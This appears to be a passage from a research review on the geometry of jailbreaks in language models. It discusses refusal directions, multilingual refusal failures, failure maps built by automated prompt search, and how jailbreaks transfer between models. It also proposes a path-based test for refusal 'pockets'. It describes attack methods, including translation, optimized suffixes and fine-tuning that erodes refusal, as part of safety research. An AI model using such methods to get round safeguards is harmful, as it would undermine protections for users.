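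Exaggerating the weight change from safety training made models trained with the weakest method more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving their performance on safe inputs. A single adjustment would have been less likely to help if each jailbreak had reached an unrelated gap. Jain and colleagues worked mostly with toy networks in this 2024 study, but they found similar clusters of safe and unsafe activations in Llama-2 and Llama-3.

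In larger models, different jailbreaks can be in different regions of activation space. Gao and colleagues found that in Vicuna's middle layers, jailbreaks were closer to benign prompts, while in deeper layers they formed clusters that partly overlapped the harmful prompts. The optimized suffixes that Derya and Sunar studied lay well outside both the benign and harmful groups. The third premise may therefore hold for only some jailbreaks.

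Training also affects how many directions refusals occupy. In the toy networks, all unsafe inputs had the same correct output, and a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among their activations, compared with 12% for safe inputs. Labunets confirmed the link between varied refusal openings and higher stable rank. He fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 different opening words, and compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the time. Neither a higher rank nor a larger number of steering directions means that the refusal region has more separate pieces.

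These shapes can also change after safety training ends. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples can shift the refusal direction and distort the refusal cone. A map of an open model's refusal region may therefore be inaccurate for a fine-tuned copy.

### Refusal across languages

Comparing languages is a good test of the coverage argument, because safety data probably covers English much better than languages with little text online. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests, each paired with a similarly worded harmless one, into 18 languages. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data each has and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

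Given plain translations of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% in the best-resourced language tier and more than 70% in the lower two. Some of these replies may not have been harmful. Ifebi and colleagues removed replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, then counted any that their judge didn't classify as a refusal, including fluent replies that misunderstood the request.

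The activations suggest two reasons for the failures. In all but the lowest tier, a linear probe could separate harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.85. The models apparently represented the harm, but the activations didn't reach far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For some languages in the lowest tier, the probe performed close to chance in late layers, so the models may not have represented the harm there.

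Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions that encode harm in English and in other languages. It was 40 to 65 degrees for the best-resourced languages and 85 to 90 degrees for the least-resourced. If only the part of the harm signal along the English direction triggers refusal, half of the signal would contribute at 60 degrees and about 9% at 85 degrees.

These angles are probably too large, since a probe trained on a few hundred pairs in thousands of dimensions picks up a lot of noise. Even two probes trained on different English requests might point in noticeably different directions. For the lowest tier, where the probes barely worked, an angle near 90 degrees may mostly be due to noise.

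*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives further evidence that harm and language are hard to separate inside a model. In Llama and Qwen, the features that respond to harm were most entangled with language identity in late layers. In Gemma, this entanglement largely disappeared in late layers, and English was the least entangled language.

The multilingual results support a weaker version of the second premise, in which refusal fades as prompts become less like English. This can happen without pockets in the refusal region. If a model refuses when $\hat r \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold, harmful requests below the threshold lie on the same side of a flat boundary as benign ones. Wu and colleagues likewise describe jailbreaks as exploiting a gap between recognizing harm and refusing, which can also exist without pockets.

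### Maps of failing prompts

A map of where a model fails would make the coverage argument easier to assess. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) drew one in *Manifold of Failure* by placing prompts on a 25-by-25 grid. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirect the request was and on how much authority the speaker claimed, and these two scores determined the prompt's cell.

A search program then produced up to 15,000 variations of the prompts and in each cell kept the one that drew the most harmful reply. Two other language models scored the replies in ten categories of harm, and a cell counted as failing if its highest score was above 0.5.

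| Model | Cells with a prompt | Failing cells | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Llama's failures cover nearly all of the explored map. GPT-OSS-20B's map mixes failing and safe cells, a pattern that Munshi and colleagues interpret as "holes" that developers could patch. GPT-5-Mini has no failing cells because none of its scores exceeds the cut-off of 0.5, but its average score is 0.47. At least 70% of its cells would therefore have failed with a cut-off of 0.4.

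The cut-off may be less arbitrary than this suggests. The judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their confidence scores each seem to have made up half of the score. If so, a reply that both judges voted safe could not score above 0.5, and GPT-5-Mini's ceiling would mean that they never voted any of its replies unsafe.

The grid is a two-dimensional map of prompts, not of activation space. Neighbouring cells can contain requests on different topics, because topic isn't one of the coordinates. A failing cell contains at least one successful jailbreak, but the model may refuse other prompts in the same cell. So even Llama's nearly solid block of failures doesn't show that its jailbreaks form one connected region.

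GPT-OSS-20B's mosaic could in principle be stronger evidence. If the scores varied continuously with the model's input and the search had found every failure, separate patches in the mosaic would mean separate regions of harmful answers, because a continuous function can't split a connected region. But the search placed prompts in only 227 of the 625 cells, and any of the others could contain failures that connect the patches.

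Separate regions of harmful answers would not necessarily be pockets. The map marks only whether a reply is harmful, so a safe cell can contain either a refusal or a harmless answer. If harmless answers separate two harmful regions, both belong to the same compliance region. Finding a pocket would require a map that marks refusals separately and includes ordinary benign prompts.

Munshi and colleagues also argue that no continuous defence applied to a model's input can eliminate these failures without making the model less useful, and call the failures "topologically invariant". They support this with a lower bound on how harmful replies remain after a defence, and found no violations when they tested three defences on Llama. But with their estimated constants, the bound is negative for any prompt more than about 0.006 from the safe ones, and no result beyond that distance could violate it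 because harm scores can't be negative. The defences also changed the map considerably. With the most effective one, only 27.3% of the original failing cells still failed.

### Why models share weaknesses

Munshi and colleagues compared maps of five further models and found that, for each pair, 48% to 69% of the cells that appeared on at least one map appeared on both. This overlap is evidence against jailbreaks depending on random pockets, which should differ from model to model. Some of the overlap probably comes from using the same search method on every model.

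In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied shared weaknesses in 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored how harmful and useful each reply was. They measured a prompt's strength on one model by the average score of its replies, and counted it as successful on another model if at least one reply there scored 0.5 or more.

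To compare how two models represent text, they recorded activations for 10,000 harmless prompts, four-fifths of the way through each model. They linked every prompt to its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, giving two sets of links, $G$ and $G'$, and calculated

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. When two models had very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similar representations aren't necessary for jailbreaks to transfer.

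Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained one model on another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and on its own refusals of harmful requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the trained model became more likely to work on the other model.

They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a shared flaw in how models represent text, not "isolated loopholes" or just a failure of safety training to generalize. The experiment is good evidence that representations matter, but it may have a selection effect because they measured transfer only for jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model. If the extra refusals made that model harder to jailbreak, the prompts that still worked could be ones that work on almost any model.

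The result is also compatible with the coverage argument. Two models may be trained to refuse similar requests. If they also represent text similarly, refusal should spread to similar regions in both and leave similar gaps. As with image classifiers, shared weaknesses are therefore evidence against random pockets, but not against pockets that similar training produces in every model.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten but broke its identically trained twin less often. Most of these prompts did not fail completely on the twin. Small shifts in a shared border would explain this more naturally than pockets that exist in only one of the two models. Jailbreaks also carried over more often between models built on the same pretrained model than between models built on different ones.

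### A direct test for pockets

A direct test would look for a path between the activations of a jailbroken request and an ordinary benign one along which the model always gives a coherent answer. Such a path would prove that the jailbroken activation is not in a pocket. Fawzi and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers, but no published study appears to have run this one on a language model.

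The closest experiment used models that accept images as well as text. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) joined two jailbreak images by a curved path. All 21 points sampled on the path worked as jailbreaks, compared with 12 of 21 on the straight line between the images. This suggests that the two jailbreaks belong to one connected region that isn't convex. But neither endpoint was an ordinary benign input, so both jailbreaks could lie in a pocket separate from such inputs.

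The paths that Chen and colleagues traced from refused prompts to jailbreaks don't settle the question either, because they never reach a benign prompt.

The paired requests in *Minionese* would be a convenient starting point. Researchers could choose a language in which a model answers both a harmful request and its harmless partner. The two prompts have nearly the same structure, so matching their token positions should be fairly easy. They could then move the activations at all positions together along the straight line from one prompt to the other. If the border were flat, the model would not refuse anywhere on that line, so a refusal partway would rule out a flat border in that space, and researchers could look for a path around the refusals.

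A path through the input embeddings would be the most informative, because pieces can merge at later layers but not split. Finding one would show that the two prompts are connected at every layer, while failing to find one would show much less.

At each point on the path, researchers would need to sample several replies and sort them into refusals, answers and incoherent text. Twenty replies would usually be enough to recognize a point well outside the refusal region. A model that refused half the time would give two or fewer refusals in 20 replies only about 0.02% of the time.

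The model could still refuse between the tested points. Suppose the probability of refusal is at most 0.2 at every tested point, the points are one unit apart, and the probability changes by at most 0.4 per unit. Every point on the path is within half a unit of a tested point, so the probability never exceeds 0.4. For a real model, researchers could estimate how fast the probability changes near the path, but a guaranteed limit on that rate would probably be too loose to be useful.

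A failed search could mean that the jailbreak is in a pocket or that the search wasn't good enough. Running the same search between pairs of unrelated benign prompts would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also create an artificial pocket by treating every activation in a thick shell around the jailbroken one as a refusal. If the search found a path through the shell, it would be jumping over refusals between the points it tested. If the search connected almost every benign pair, found no path through the shell, and could not connect jailbroken activations to benign ones, that would be the first strong evidence of pockets in a language model.
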